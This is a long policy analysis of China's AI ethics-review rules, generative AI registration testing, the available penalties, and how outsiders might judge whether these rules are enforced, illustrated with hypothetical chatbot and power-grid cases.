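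It is not obvious whether generative AI registration meets the ethics condition. The CAC and six ministries issued the interim measures for generative AI services in July 2023. PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, noted that the final version added the Law on Progress of Science and Technology to its legal bases, which is also a legal basis for the ethics rules. The interim measures also require providers to respect social morality and ethics, but this is a general duty that doesn't involve a committee.

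Officials probably expect registration to qualify. MIIT wants the exemption to ease the burden on companies, and it would do little to ease it if it didn't cover generative AI.

### What generative AI registration tests

A provider needs the CAC's registration before it launches a generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. It applies through the CAC's provincial office and includes its own safety assessment of the service. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, supports this procedure and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is recommended, not compulsory, but a provider that wants to pass has good reason to follow it. Universities, state institutes, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

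The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Risk group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as subversion, terrorism or pornography | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
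| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the topics of the other 870. Three-quarters of the required questions concern political and social values or discrimination.

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and judge the model's answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 questions and check the answers with software. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The pass mark doesn't depend on how serious the bad answers are, so a model tested on 1,000 questions would pass with 100 mild stereotypes or with 100 calls for violence.

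The assessors also test whether the model refuses the right questions. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, and the assessors test the model on at least 300 from each set. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model can't do well by refusing all political questions.

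Training data is checked separately. The provider samples each source before collecting from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It samples the data again after collection. Assessors then manually review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

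Registration therefore involves examining the model's behaviour, which an expert panel doesn't have to do. It may well be stricter than a panel on fairness and privacy. For example, the setting that keeps users' messages out of training must be reachable in four clicks or fewer.

The standard covers controllability in much less detail. It calls for continuous monitoring, emergency measures and backups, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a person can stop or correct the system. It also doesn't address whether the project's benefits justify its risks, which a committee must consider and a panel can question. CSET also finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and change their models quickly.

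### Does registration require proof of an ethics review?

Geopolitechs says that registering an algorithm requires such proof, but the articles that come closest to this claim don't support it. If the claim were right, a company that skipped the expert panel would at least have to show the CAC its committee's approval.

Article 12 lists what a project leader must send to the committee or service centre. Article 30 requires organisations to register their committees and listed projects on MOST's ethics platform, which is separate from the CAC's procedure. Article 26 does connect ethics review with algorithm registration, because registering an algorithm can remove the need for a second ethics review.

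The claim may come from the CAC's older rules. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms require providers to have a system for S&T ethics review, among other internal controls. The CAC could use its own forms to ask companies for proof of that system or of a particular project's approval. Article 30 also requires MOST to share ethics registration data with the other departments, so the CAC may be able to look up a listed project without asking the company.

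### A public chatbot

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou plans to train a large language model and offer it as a free chatbot. Its committee approves the project and then checks whether it falls under the re-examination list. The company will need to register the chatbot with the CAC because it can shape public opinion or mobilise society, and the list uses similar wording. Telling the committee that the chatbot lacks this ability would be inconsistent with the registration, so the committee decides that the list covers the model.

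The company can now either apply to Zhejiang province for a panel of outside experts or rely on the exemption in Article 26. Most companies would presumably prefer the exemption, since they have to register their chatbots anyway.

Re-examination happens before development starts, while registration happens before the public launch. If the company can rely on a registration that it will seek later, no outside expert needs to look at the project until the model has been trained. If the company must already have completed registration, as CnTechPost's wording suggests, the exemption helps only with later versions of a model, not a company's first. The text supports either reading, but MIIT aims to reduce the burden on companies, which points towards the more lenient one.

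Nine months later, the chatbot gives acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 questions that assessors check by hand, and to 945 in the software test. It also does well on refusals, and the CAC registers it. A panel might have asked the committee about teenagers who talk to the chatbot every night. The registration test can catch a single answer that harms someone's mental health, but it would probably miss a dependence that grows over months of friendly conversation.

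The result changes if the company builds the same model for a client that wants to plan opinion campaigns, and lets only the client's staff use it. The standard covers services to the public, so this model probably wouldn't go through registration. Without registration, the company would have no exemption and would need the panel's review.

### An autonomous controller for a power grid

A central enterprise that runs a power grid wants to build AI software that prevents blackouts. The software would open and close switches across a province in less than a second, without a human operator's approval. A mistake could cut power to hospitals, so the project belongs on the list as a highly autonomous system in a setting with safety risks.

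The company could probably stay off the list by having an operator confirm each switch. A version that acts unless the operator objects within two seconds is harder to classify, but a careful committee would treat it as highly autonomous because few people could understand a fault across a province in that time.

As a central enterprise, the company applies to a ministry, but the 2026 text doesn't make clear which one. The 2023 Measures pointed to the ministry in charge of the relevant industry, which suggests an energy regulator, while the 2026 text refers only to "relevant departments" under the State Council. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) reproduces the notice, whose ten issuers include MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, but not the National Energy Administration, which regulates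 the power industry. MIIT leads on AI ethics, so it is a sensible first place to ask. If a private software company led the project instead, it would apply to its province, although the controller and its risks would be the same.

The exemption is unlikely to apply to the controller, which offers no generative AI service to the public and involves neither recommendations nor deep synthesis. Article 26 leaves its list of areas open, so an approval from the power industry could count if it included ethical requirements, but a permit covering only electrical equipment would not.

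Building the controller on a large language model wouldn't change much. The registration standard mentions critical infrastructure and automatic control, and it requires protection that suits the level of risk. But the two special risks it lists for these uses are inaccurate and unreliable content. Testing for those risks makes sense for a chatbot that answers engineers' questions, but it would reveal little about whether a controller would open the wrong switch.

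Suppose the ministry receives the application on 4 November 2026 and has until 4 December to reply. It appoints a panel of two power engineers, an AI specialist, an ethicist and a lawyer. The committee had approved the controller because it handled all 800 faults in the company's simulations. One of the engineers notices that every simulation used accurate sensor readings, although a storm or a cyberattack could produce false ones. She convinces three colleagues, and the panel votes four to one against approval.

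If she had convinced only two, neither side would have had the four votes it needed, and the Measures don't say what happens then. The file described the simulations in enough detail for her to find the problem. If it had given only the number of faults and the success rate, the panel would have had to ask for more detail.

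## What can be punished, and by whom

If the power company built its controller after the panel refused approval, it would commit a violation under Article 47 of the 2023 Measures. But that article sets no penalty, so an official who wanted to punish the company would have to find one in another law.

Ethics review is still a legal duty. Article 103 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology (the Progress Law) requires research institutes, universities, companies and public institutions to set up a review mechanism and review their research. The English text is in China Daily's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021). The 2023 Measures fill in the details, and in its covering notice MOST instructs government departments and other organisations to carry them out. A company therefore can't treat the Measures as advice, which it could do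 with the 2021 Norms.

### The legal rank of the Measures

Chinese ministries issue departmental rules (部门规章), a form of legislation, by numbered order. Normative documents (规范性文件) rank lower and usually come with a notice. The 2023 Measures appear to be a normative document, because MOST issued them with a notice and CSET's link to the Chinese text includes a folder called "gfxwj", apparently the pinyin initials of 规范性文件. By contrast, MOST issued its 2026 provisions on investigating violations in research (*科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定*) as Order No. 24.

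A normative document can't create a fine or any other administrative penalty, such as a warning or confiscation. Article 16 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) reserves that power for laws, administrative regulations and government rules, which include departmental rules. The State Council repeated this in a notice on applying the law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), and declared any penalty created by a normative document void.

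Reissuing the 2023 Measures as a departmental rule might not make it much easier to fine people for skipping ethics review. Such a rule can create a fine only where no law or administrative regulation already covers the conduct. The State Council caps these fines at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm people's life and health or financial security, unless it approves more. The Progress Law already covers unethical research, and where a law covers the conduct, a ministry can only add detail within the penalties that law sets. A clear fine for skipping ethics review would probably have to come from the legislature or the State Council.

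The 2026 AI Measures were also issued with a notice, so the same limit should apply to them. The Administrative Penalty Law also forbids penalties based on unpublished provisions, so no one should be punished under the AI Measures for conduct in the almost two weeks between the date on them and their publication.

### Which acts are violations

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures names five violations by organisations and their researchers:

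- obtaining approval by fraud, or forging or altering approval documents
- carrying out a project on the re-examination list without passing both reviews
- carrying out any other project without the approval it needs
- going beyond what the committee approved
- interfering with a review or obstructing it

A final clause covers any other breach of the Measures. Officials would have to rely on this clause to punish a company that never set up a required committee or never filed an annual report.

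Under Article 48, committees and their members commit a violation if they use false material to help an organisation get approval, show favouritism, abuse their power or neglect their duty. 周, 孙 and 周 said some committees stamped applications without reading them, which could well count as neglect.

Both articles leave punishment to the "agency with jurisdiction", acting under other laws and provisions. A violator must also compensate anyone it has harmed, and faces prosecution if the act is a crime. 顾 and colleagues noted that the Measures set no specific liability, so a company has to look for its liability in the Civil Code, the Criminal Law and the Progress Law.

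Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures doesn't list violations. In Geopolitechs' translation, officials are to punish breaches under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Progress Law and other provisions. The first three mainly punish breaches of the duties they set out. If a company trained a hiring model on stolen CVs, officials could punish it under the Personal Information Protection Law whether or not a committee had reviewed the project. If the company obtained the CVs lawfully and kept them secure but skipped the review, the Progress Law is probably the only one of the four that officials could use.

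### What the Progress Law allows

Article 107 of the Progress Law bans research and its applications if they endanger national security, public interests or human health, or violate research integrity or ethics. Article 112 sets out the consequences:

1. The competent department orders the violator to correct the violation.
2. If the violator received public research money or made illegal gains, the department stops the project, recovers the money and confiscates the gains.
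3. In serious cases, the department also makes the violation public and imposes penalties "according to law". For a set period, it bars the violator from publicly funded research and from applying for permits for the activity concerned.

The managers and other people directly responsible can face penalties too.

The Progress Law's paragraph on ethics doesn't mention a fine, but the next paragraph, on faked results and the trade in academic papers, does. So a researcher who skips ethics review apparently doesn't risk a fine under the Progress Law itself. The words "according to law" could allow a fine under other rules, and Article 115 lets other laws and administrative regulations supply penalties that the Progress Law lacks. But officials would still need to find a law or regulation that punishes the conduct.

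Article 113 probably fits a missed review better, because it covers research that breaks the relevant management rules, and a project can skip the committee and still be harmless. Officials can set a deadline for correction, issue a warning or public reprimand, recover public money and stop publicly funded work. In serious cases, they can temporarily ban the violator from publicly funded work. Under Article 107, serious violators also go into a database of research dishonesty.

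Order No. 24, in force since 20 March 2026, is more detailed but doesn't provide for fines either. An organisation can lose access to publicly funded research for up to two years, for two to five years, or for longer, even permanently, depending on the damage. However, Article 47 leaves unethical research to the Progress Law and other legislation. Investigators may follow the order's procedure in such cases, but its scale of bans can serve as a guide at most.

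### A private company without state grants

A hypothetical private company in Chengdu sells an AI system that interviews job applicants. Investors paid for its development, and sales have brought in 8 million yuan. The provincial authorities then discover that no ethics committee reviewed it.

| Measure | Article of the Progress Law | Effect on this company |
|---|---|---|
| Order to correct the violation | 112, 113 | Applies in full |
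| Warning or public reprimand | 113 | Could cost it customers |
| Recovery of public money | 112, 113 | None |
| Confiscation of illegal gains | 112 | Potentially large, if officials treat the sales income as illegal |
| Making a serious violation public | 112 | Could cost it customers |
| Ban on publicly funded research | 112, 113 | Matters only if it wants grants later |
| Ban on applying for permits | 112 | Matters only if its work needs a permit |
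| Fine | None named for ethics | Possible only under another law |

Confiscation of illegal gains could be the most expensive measure. The Administrative Penalty Law defines these as gains obtained from a violation of law. The company would argue that customers paid for a working product and that it earned nothing by skipping the ethics review. An official could reply that the company should never have developed the product without approval. The Progress Law doesn't specify how much of the 8 million yuan would count as illegal gains.

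The scope of the ban on permits is also unclear. Generative AI registration is formally a filing rather than a permit, so a company under such a ban might still be able to register a chatbot.

The correction order may matter more than it first appears, because officials could use it to tell the company to get the review it missed. The committee or service centre could then refuse to approve a product already on sale, or demand changes to it. A company that cooperates might complete the process quickly and pay only for the review.

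The company could face a heavy fine if it also mishandled applicants' data. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan, or 5% of the previous year's turnover, in serious cases. But the fine would be for misusing data, so a company that handled data properly wouldn't face it.

### The records a company must file

A company that sets up a committee on 1 October 2026 must register its members, charter and working rules on MOST's national platform by 31 October. If the committee gives final approval to a listed project on 15 December, the company has until 14 January 2027 to register the project. By 31 March 2027 it must also file a report on the committee's work in 2026 and another on the progress of its listed projects. It must update the registrations when details change. Service centres must also register and report every year.

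A project that is excused from expert panel review under the exemption for registered AI should still appear on the platform. Article 44 of the 2023 Measures requires every approved project on the list to be registered, and the exemption removes only the second review. The Hangzhou company would therefore have to register its chatbot project even if no outside expert examined it.

The platform has no separate entries for projects off the list. The committee's annual report might describe them, but the Measures don't specify what the report must contain. An official could use the platform to find a listed project that lacks an expert opinion, or a large AI developer that has no registered committee.

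### The organisation investigates itself first

Under Article 49 of the 2023 Measures, an organisation has the first responsibility for investigating ethics violations within it. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the department above it investigates. A private company usually has no such department, so the province's science and technology department takes the case. If a project has a government grant, the body that manages the grant organises the investigation. Provincial and industry departments handle "major" cases, but the Measures don't define "major".

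Several offices could be involved in a case against a private AI company. The province may have chosen its industry department to oversee AI ethics, but Article 49 sends companies suspected of violations to the science and technology department. 顾 and colleagues thought industry ministries might have first claim on cases in their own fields, which for AI would point to MIIT. The CAC also has its own powers under the data laws. Any of these bodies might act, but they might also all wait for one another.

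Starting with the employer makes some practical sense because the employer has the project files, knows the staff and can stop the work the same day. The Chinese text of Article 112, which 顾 and colleagues quote, lets a researcher's employer order the correction, but China Daily's translation omits this.

The employer may also profit from the project. If an engineer at the Chengdu company complains internally about the missing review, the company first has to decide who broke the rules. It keeps control of the investigation if it blames a product manager, but the case should go to the province if it accepts that its directors chose to skip the review. Articles 49 to 51 don't require the company to tell the province what it found. A committee that approved a project must help investigate complaints about it, so it may have to examine its own decision.

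Article 46 lets anyone complain directly to the provincial or industry department, so the engineer does not have to go through the company. The 2026 AI Measures also require authorities and organisations to set up channels for such complaints.

Order No. 24 shows how an official investigation might run. A department that receives a complaint has 15 working days to decide whether to accept it. The complaint must name its target, describe a specific violation and include evidence or a lead that officials can check. An employee can meet these requirements much more easily than a rejected job applicant can. The investigation should take no more than six months, but it may be extended by up to six more. Investigators may inspect laboratories, check original data and commission repeat tests. These powers go beyond those the 2023 Measures explicitly give an expert panel.

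Under the order, an organisation that hides or tolerates its staff's violations also commits a violation itself and can lose access to public research funding. A university would take that threat seriously, but it gives the Chengdu company little reason to disclose violations.

### The He Jiankui case

China's best-known research ethics case ended in prison sentences, but under a law on medical practice. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells, because the girls' father carried the virus.

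He Jiankui's records included an ethics approval from a private hospital in Shenzhen. The head of the hospital's ethics panel told the Associated Press that the panel considered the work ethical. The hospital then denied that the panel had met to discuss the project and said the signatures on the form appeared to be forged. In January 2019, Xinhua reported that provincial investigators had concluded that He forged the ethics papers.

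On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. According to Xinhua, He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. One colleague received two years, and the other a suspended sentence of eighteen months. The court found that none of the three was a licensed doctor and that they had deliberately broken the rules on research and medicine.

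Prosecutors charged He Jiankui under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a doctor's licence if the circumstances are serious. Ethics guidelines issued by MOST and the health ministry in 2003 already prohibited implanting research embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty, and ministries can't create crimes. Prosecutors therefore needed an existing offence, and this one applied because He had no licence. The forged approval counted against him, but a licensed doctor who had forged the same form and edited the same embryos would have been much harder to convict under Article 336.

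The legislature later filled this gap for embryos. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal has been a crime under the Criminal Law if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is seven years.

AI developers don't need a licence like a doctor's, so prosecutors couldn't prosecute them the same way. If the Chengdu company had forged an ethics approval, prosecutors might charge someone with forging an institution's official seal. If it had never applied for a review, and nobody had been hurt, it is hard to see what crime they could charge.

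## How to tell whether the rules are enforced

If provincial officials ordered the Chengdu company to get the review it had missed, people outside the company might never hear about it. Most of the records the ethics rules require stay in the organisation's own files or go to a government office, so an outside observer has to rely on indirect signs. The easiest to find are new committees, service centres and local rules. These show that someone has prepared to review projects, but an observer also needs evidence that reviews take place and that officials act when one is missed.

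### The records that enforcement would leave

Six kinds of record would help. Neither set of measures appears to require anyone to publish the first four.

| Record | Who holds it | Public? | What published studies offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee registrations | MOST's national platform | Apparently not required | Rates from a 2024 survey |
| Re-examination decisions | The province or ministry, the applicant and MOST's platform | Apparently not required | A report that several provinces had started, without totals |
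| Refusals | The ethics committee | Apparently not required | No totals |
| Suspended projects | The ethics committee | Apparently not required | No totals |
| Penalties | The department that imposes them | Required for some | The He Jiankui case, but no AI case |
| Inspections | The department that inspects | Varies | Totals for other AI rules only |

Article 3 of MOST's 2023 Measures requires the review system and its procedures to be public, but not decisions on particular projects. An observer can therefore ask a company for its committee's charter and working rules, and a company that can't produce them probably doesn't have a functioning committee.

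Local governments collect more than they publish. Under Chongqing's guidance, in force since 1 February 2025, an organisation that sets up a committee must register on MOST's platform and send the city's science and technology bureau a form listing the members and how many specialise in AI, medicine, life sciences, ethics and law. Every year the organisation sends another form with the committee's budget, the number of meetings and the number of projects reviewed under each procedure. This form has separate lines for appeals, follow-up reviews and expert re-examinations.

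The yearly form has no line for refusals or suspensions, so a committee that approved all 40 of its projects could submit the same figures as one that refused ten of 40. The committee's running list of projects has a column for remarks but none for outcomes. Outcomes appear in the record of each meeting, which has a space for votes to stop or suspend approved research. An inspector who visited the committee could count the refusals from these records in an afternoon.

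The guidance does not require the bureau to publish the forms. A resident could ask for them under China's regulations on open government information, which cover records that an agency already holds, but the bureau could withhold trade secrets. Asking only for the total number of re-examinations in the city would be a modest request, and the answer would be more informative than most official announcements.

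### Looking for a published case

An observer should search mainly in Chinese, because English accounts mostly cover the release of new rules. A good starting phrase is 未经科技伦理审查 ("without S&T ethics review"), combined with 责令改正 ("ordered to correct"), 通报 (a public notice about a violation) or 约谈 (a regulator's summons to a meeting). The phrase for the second review is 专家复核意见 ("expert re-examination opinion"). The search should include the sites of provincial science departments and universities, which may post notices that do not appear on MOST's site. Many results will probably be irrelevant because they concern medicine or laboratory animals.

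Published commentary offers no AI enforcement case. 周, 孙 and 周 called in 2024 for heavier punishment of ethics violations, but described no punished AI project. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026) reports a survey of 313 institutions about their ethics governance. Some said that procedures for holding violators to account were still unsound, but the article reports no penalties. Neither group set out to search official notices, so their articles are weak evidence that no notice of a punished AI project exists.

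Formal penalties should be easier to find than other measures. Article 48 of the Administrative Penalty Law requires agencies to publish penalty decisions that have a certain social impact. But the most likely response to a missed ethics review is an order to correct it, which generally doesn't count as a penalty. Officials could therefore enforce the rules regularly but make few decisions that the law requires agencies to publish.

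### Generative AI registration is easier to follow

The CAC publishes a list of the generative AI services that have completed its registration. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 registered that year (*AI Safety in China*, 2025). The total has since quadrupled.

| Date | Registered services | Applications that use a registered model |
|---|---:|---:|
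| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The right-hand column covers a lighter, local procedure for products that directly use a model already on the register. The totals for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's 330 new applications gives the 105 for 2024. The April figures are from Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗* ("Has your company registered its AI?"), a lawyers' guide to registration. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the August totals. The latest totals come from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC added 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it added in all of 2025.

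An outsider can also check whether a single product is registered. The CAC tells companies to display the name and registration number of the model they use, in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Someone checking the Hangzhou chatbot could look for its number and compare it with the CAC's list, but they would have to ask the company whether an ethics committee had approved the chatbot.

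Concordia AI compares the process behind each published entry to licensing, because the provincial and national offices must both approve a service and regulators get access to the model before launch. But the CAC's notice doesn't include the number of failed applications, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate from it either.

The register also misses much of what ethics review is supposed to cover. ABC Color notes that the totals don't equal the number of models or of companies. Qian studied more than 6,000 records from the CAC's generative AI and deep synthesis registers in *China's AI Landscape* and found that an entry usually stands for a whole family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and most updates don't appear. The registers also exclude companies' internal tools and research that never reaches the public. The ethics rules cover such research if it carries the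 relevant risks, so even a complete register of public services couldn't replace a register of ethics reviews.

The CAC also publicises its enforcement. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, and failure to register was among the first targets. Mondaq's guide reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products that broke the rules. The CAC also removed over 1,300 AI goods from sale. These totals cover many kinds of violation, and the guide doesn't give a separate figure for failure to register.

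Sometimes the public also learns the company's name. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of AI governance in 2025, reports that Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao (筑梦岛), a chat app with AI characters, over vulgar content. It also reports that AI penalties nationwide mostly concerned content and registration. The review covers the draft AI ethics rules under new legislation, and its account of enforcement concentrates on the CAC's campaigns.

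### The bodies set up so far

Provinces have recruited experts to carry out re-examinations. According to 周, 孙 and 周, Sichuan's science and technology department asked institutions to nominate people with a doctorate or a senior professional title, a clean integrity record and knowledge of the ethics rules. The department then checked the nominations and created a provincial pool. By 2024, they write, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had also begun to build expert teams and organise re-examinations. They don't say how many projects the experts examined, or whether any involved AI.

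Several local rules rely on public research funding. Hunan has a rule on managing ethics in the projects of its provincial science programme, which appears in *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, a collection of ethics policies on a college's website. Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科学技术委员会) built a platform for researchers' credit records. The commission said in *对市政协十四届一次会议第0155号提案的答复* (2023), a reply to a member of the city's political advisory body, that it used ethics review and these records throughout the management of research projects.

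This lets officials enforce the rules without announcing anything. A Shanghai university that skipped a review could lose its next payment, and the only record might be in the commission's project files. Officials can't put the same pressure on a private company that has no grants. Chongqing's guidance applies more widely, to all organisations doing research and development in the city, but it repeats the national list of violations and adds no new penalty.

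MIIT's 2026 pilot is the largest effort so far that deals only with AI. Digital Watch's *China launches AI ethics review pilot programme* interprets it as a shift from broad principles to enforcement. But the tasks it describes are mostly preparatory: more detailed provincial rules, new committees and service centres, channels for reporting ethical concerns, training materials and a national network to monitor risks. When the pilot ends on 30 November 2026, MIIT could publish how many real projects the participating cities assessed and how many they sent back for changes. A report that counted only new centres and training courses would not show whether the rules are enforced.

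Plans for the supporting institutions are at an earlier stage. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (Concordia AI, 2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a research institute under MIIT, signalled that it would explore setting up an AI ethics service centre. This is evidence of official interest, but it shouldn't be counted as a working centre. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute also announced plans for standards to support the 2026 AI Measures.

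The survey by 夏, 王 and 葛 provides numbers on committees inside organisations. They collected answers between May and July 2024, about half a year after the 2023 Measures took effect. The last column below shows how many committees have at least seven members, the legal minimum.

| Type of organisation | Surveyed | Had a committee | Had one of legal size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Universities | 99 | 86 | 76 |
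| Research institutes | 72 | 56 | 47 |
| Hospitals and other health bodies | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Companies | 89 | 17 | 4 |

Of the 89 companies, 17 had created an ethics committee, and only four of those committees met the minimum size requirement. An observer who reads that a company has announced an ethics committee should therefore first check how many members it has, and then how many come from outside the company.

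These figures don't give the rate for AI companies. The questionnaire went to organisations that had led national research projects in biomedicine and public health since 2016. 夏 and colleagues kept only those working in fields where ethics governance matters most, such as medicine, life sciences or AI. Organisations with national medical grants have probably dealt with ethics rules more often than a typical software company, so the rate among AI companies could be even lower. But large AI companies may do better than this sample because they have more staff and attract more official attention.

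A company without a committee hasn't necessarily broken a rule, because its research may not count as sensitive or another body may review it. 周, 孙 and 周 note that drug companies mostly rely on the committees of the hospitals they work with, although they doubt whether anyone reviews the companies' research before clinical trials. An AI company that doesn't work with a hospital has no such committee to rely on. The survey predates the 2026 AI Measures, so it can serve as a baseline for judging them but can't show whether they are working.

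### How carefully committees review projects

Zhao Jingwu (赵精武, 2025), a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, concludes in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that ethics review in China is often a formality and sometimes hollow. He traces the problem to the rules themselves. In his view, nobody has settled what AI ethics review is for, so its scope, standards and procedures are vague. If he is right, more inspections wouldn't be enough, because inspectors would have no clear standard for telling a careful review from a careless one.

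The abstract of Zhao's article gives no figure for how often this happens, but others describe the same problem. 周, 孙 and 周 reported that some committees simply stamped applications. They also found that organisations valued the speed of a review over its quality and paid more attention to the first review than to the follow-ups. Follow-up reviews matter a good deal for AI because a system can change several times after the committee approves it.

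Researchers at MOST's evaluation centre also listed weak supervision, inconsistent reviews and a shortage of specialists among the system's problems (宋, 霍 and 邓, 2024, *中国科技伦理治理的问题挑战及对策建议*). Their criticism carries some weight because they work for the ministry that runs the system. But they finished revising the article on 4 September 2023, three days before the date on the 2023 Measures, so it describes the situation that the Measures were meant to improve.

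The survey by 夏 and colleagues gives a more favourable picture of daily practice, if taken at face value. Of the 313 organisations, 299 said they actively assessed the risks of their research, and 277 said they had a system to monitor ethical risks. The 277 included 67 companies, although only 17 companies had a committee. Some of these companies may have exaggerated. Others may have counted ordinary adverse-event reports, which drug companies need anyway and which 夏 and colleagues accept as a form of monitoring.

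Respondents usually ran their organisation's ethics committee or office, so they had a reason to present its work well. Even so, more than 30% of the companies had never held ethics training. During site visits, some organisations complained about inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in follow-up. These complaints seem more reliable than the high totals, because the people making them gained nothing from admitting the problems.

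State media have also acknowledged weaknesses in AI companies. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists inadequate technical means, incomplete standards and a shortage of governance tools, and presents them as problems that the 2026 AI Measures would address. This suggests that many companies weren't yet equipped for a thorough review when the Measures came out.

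Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, from late 2023, said that the 2023 Measures could become an important tool for AI safety and that their level of detail would help enforcement. But it added that their significance would depend on how strictly officials enforced them. In 2026, Concordia AI made a similar judgement about the AI Measures, saying that their impact would depend on details still to come. This seems only partly right to me, because better standards will have little effect on a company that never applies for review.

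### From "no published cases" to "no enforcement"

A thorough search might find no case of officials punishing an AI company for skipping an ethics review. That would suggest that nobody enforces the rules, but only if officials would be likely to publicise such a case.

An example with invented numbers illustrates this. An observer starts out thinking it equally likely that officials do and do not enforce the rules against AI companies. She estimates that, even if they do, there is a 70% chance that no case would have become public. If they don't, she is certain to find none. Finding none therefore raises her probability of no enforcement only from 50% to about 59%. If she instead believes that officials publicise nearly all their cases, and puts the chance of finding none despite enforcement at 10%, the same result raises it to about 91%.

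Public silence is fairly likely even if the rules are enforced, because Chinese regulators often give instructions in private. Mondaq's guide to registration describes what may be a typical case. A company added a registered model to its own product and assumed it didn't need to do anything else. During a local inspection, officials told the company to complete the missing procedure and correct the violation. The guide doesn't name the company or the place, and outsiders would know nothing about the inspection if a lawyer hadn't written about it.

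The ethics rules leave even more room for action out of public view, because the organisation investigates itself first. A committee can also stop a bad project by asking for changes until the team gives up. The system has then worked without a penalty, and perhaps without a formal refusal.

Privacy only partly explains the lack of published ethics cases. The CAC also gives private instructions, yet it publishes totals and lets some names become known, presumably because publicity warns other companies. MOST and MIIT would have the same reason to publicise at least one ethics case. The 2023 Measures have been in force since December 2023, long enough for an investigation to finish. The lack of published cases under the 2026 AI Measures means much less, because a case accepted in April 2026 could run until April 2027 if officials follow the time limits in Order No. 24.

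Weak enforcement currently looks like the better explanation for private companies. Steady pressure from officials behind the scenes should have produced more than four committees of legal size among 89 companies, even allowing for companies that didn't need one. Such private enforcement is more plausible for universities and hospitals, because most of them have committees and depend on officials for money or permission to operate. But their committees could also exist because journals and research partners ask for ethics approval.

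Enforcement should change what companies do even if nobody announces it. Someone could repeat the 2024 survey with AI companies alone, and ask how many projects their committees reviewed, sent back and refused. If most companies still had no committee and used no outside centre in 2027, officials probably had not been pressing them in private. Comparing pilot cities with similar cities outside the pilot would be more informative. If the share of companies with a committee or an outside centre rose faster in the pilot cities, that would suggest official pressure was having an effect.

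The case that regulators enforce the rules without publicizing it would be much stronger if several lawyers or former employees independently described correction orders over missing ethics reviews. A company's share prospectus might also mention such an order. Dated orders from different provinces would be strong evidence, unlike a single anonymous account.

The government could run the most direct test with records it already collects. A public chatbot that needs the CAC's registration probably also belongs on the re-examination list, in which case it must appear on MOST's platform even if no expert panel examines it. The CAC's register lists 1,245 services, so the platform should hold many generative AI projects if the rules are enforced.

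The two totals wouldn't match exactly. Some services began development before the ethics rules took effect, and one research project may lead to several products. Committees may also read the list more narrowly than the CAC reads its own rule. But if MOST's platform held only 20 such projects, these differences probably wouldn't explain the gap, and officials would have a list of companies to call. If it held several hundred, the companies would at least be registering their projects, and an inspector could open a sample of the files to check whether the committees had reviewed the projects before approving them.

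## Whether the review reaches AI safety

A committee can follow the whole review procedure without asking about severe harm. An inspector could therefore find every review in order and still not learn whether any of the models could help someone make a nerve agent. The rules come closest to AI safety in the idea of controllability, so whether a review covers AI safety depends largely on how reviewers interpret that idea.

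### What reviewers check under controllability

Article 15(5) of the 2023 Measures lists five principles, the last of which is controllability, without defining them. But in CSET's translation, the principles apply to a system's design as well as its use, so a committee can ask about control before the system is usable.

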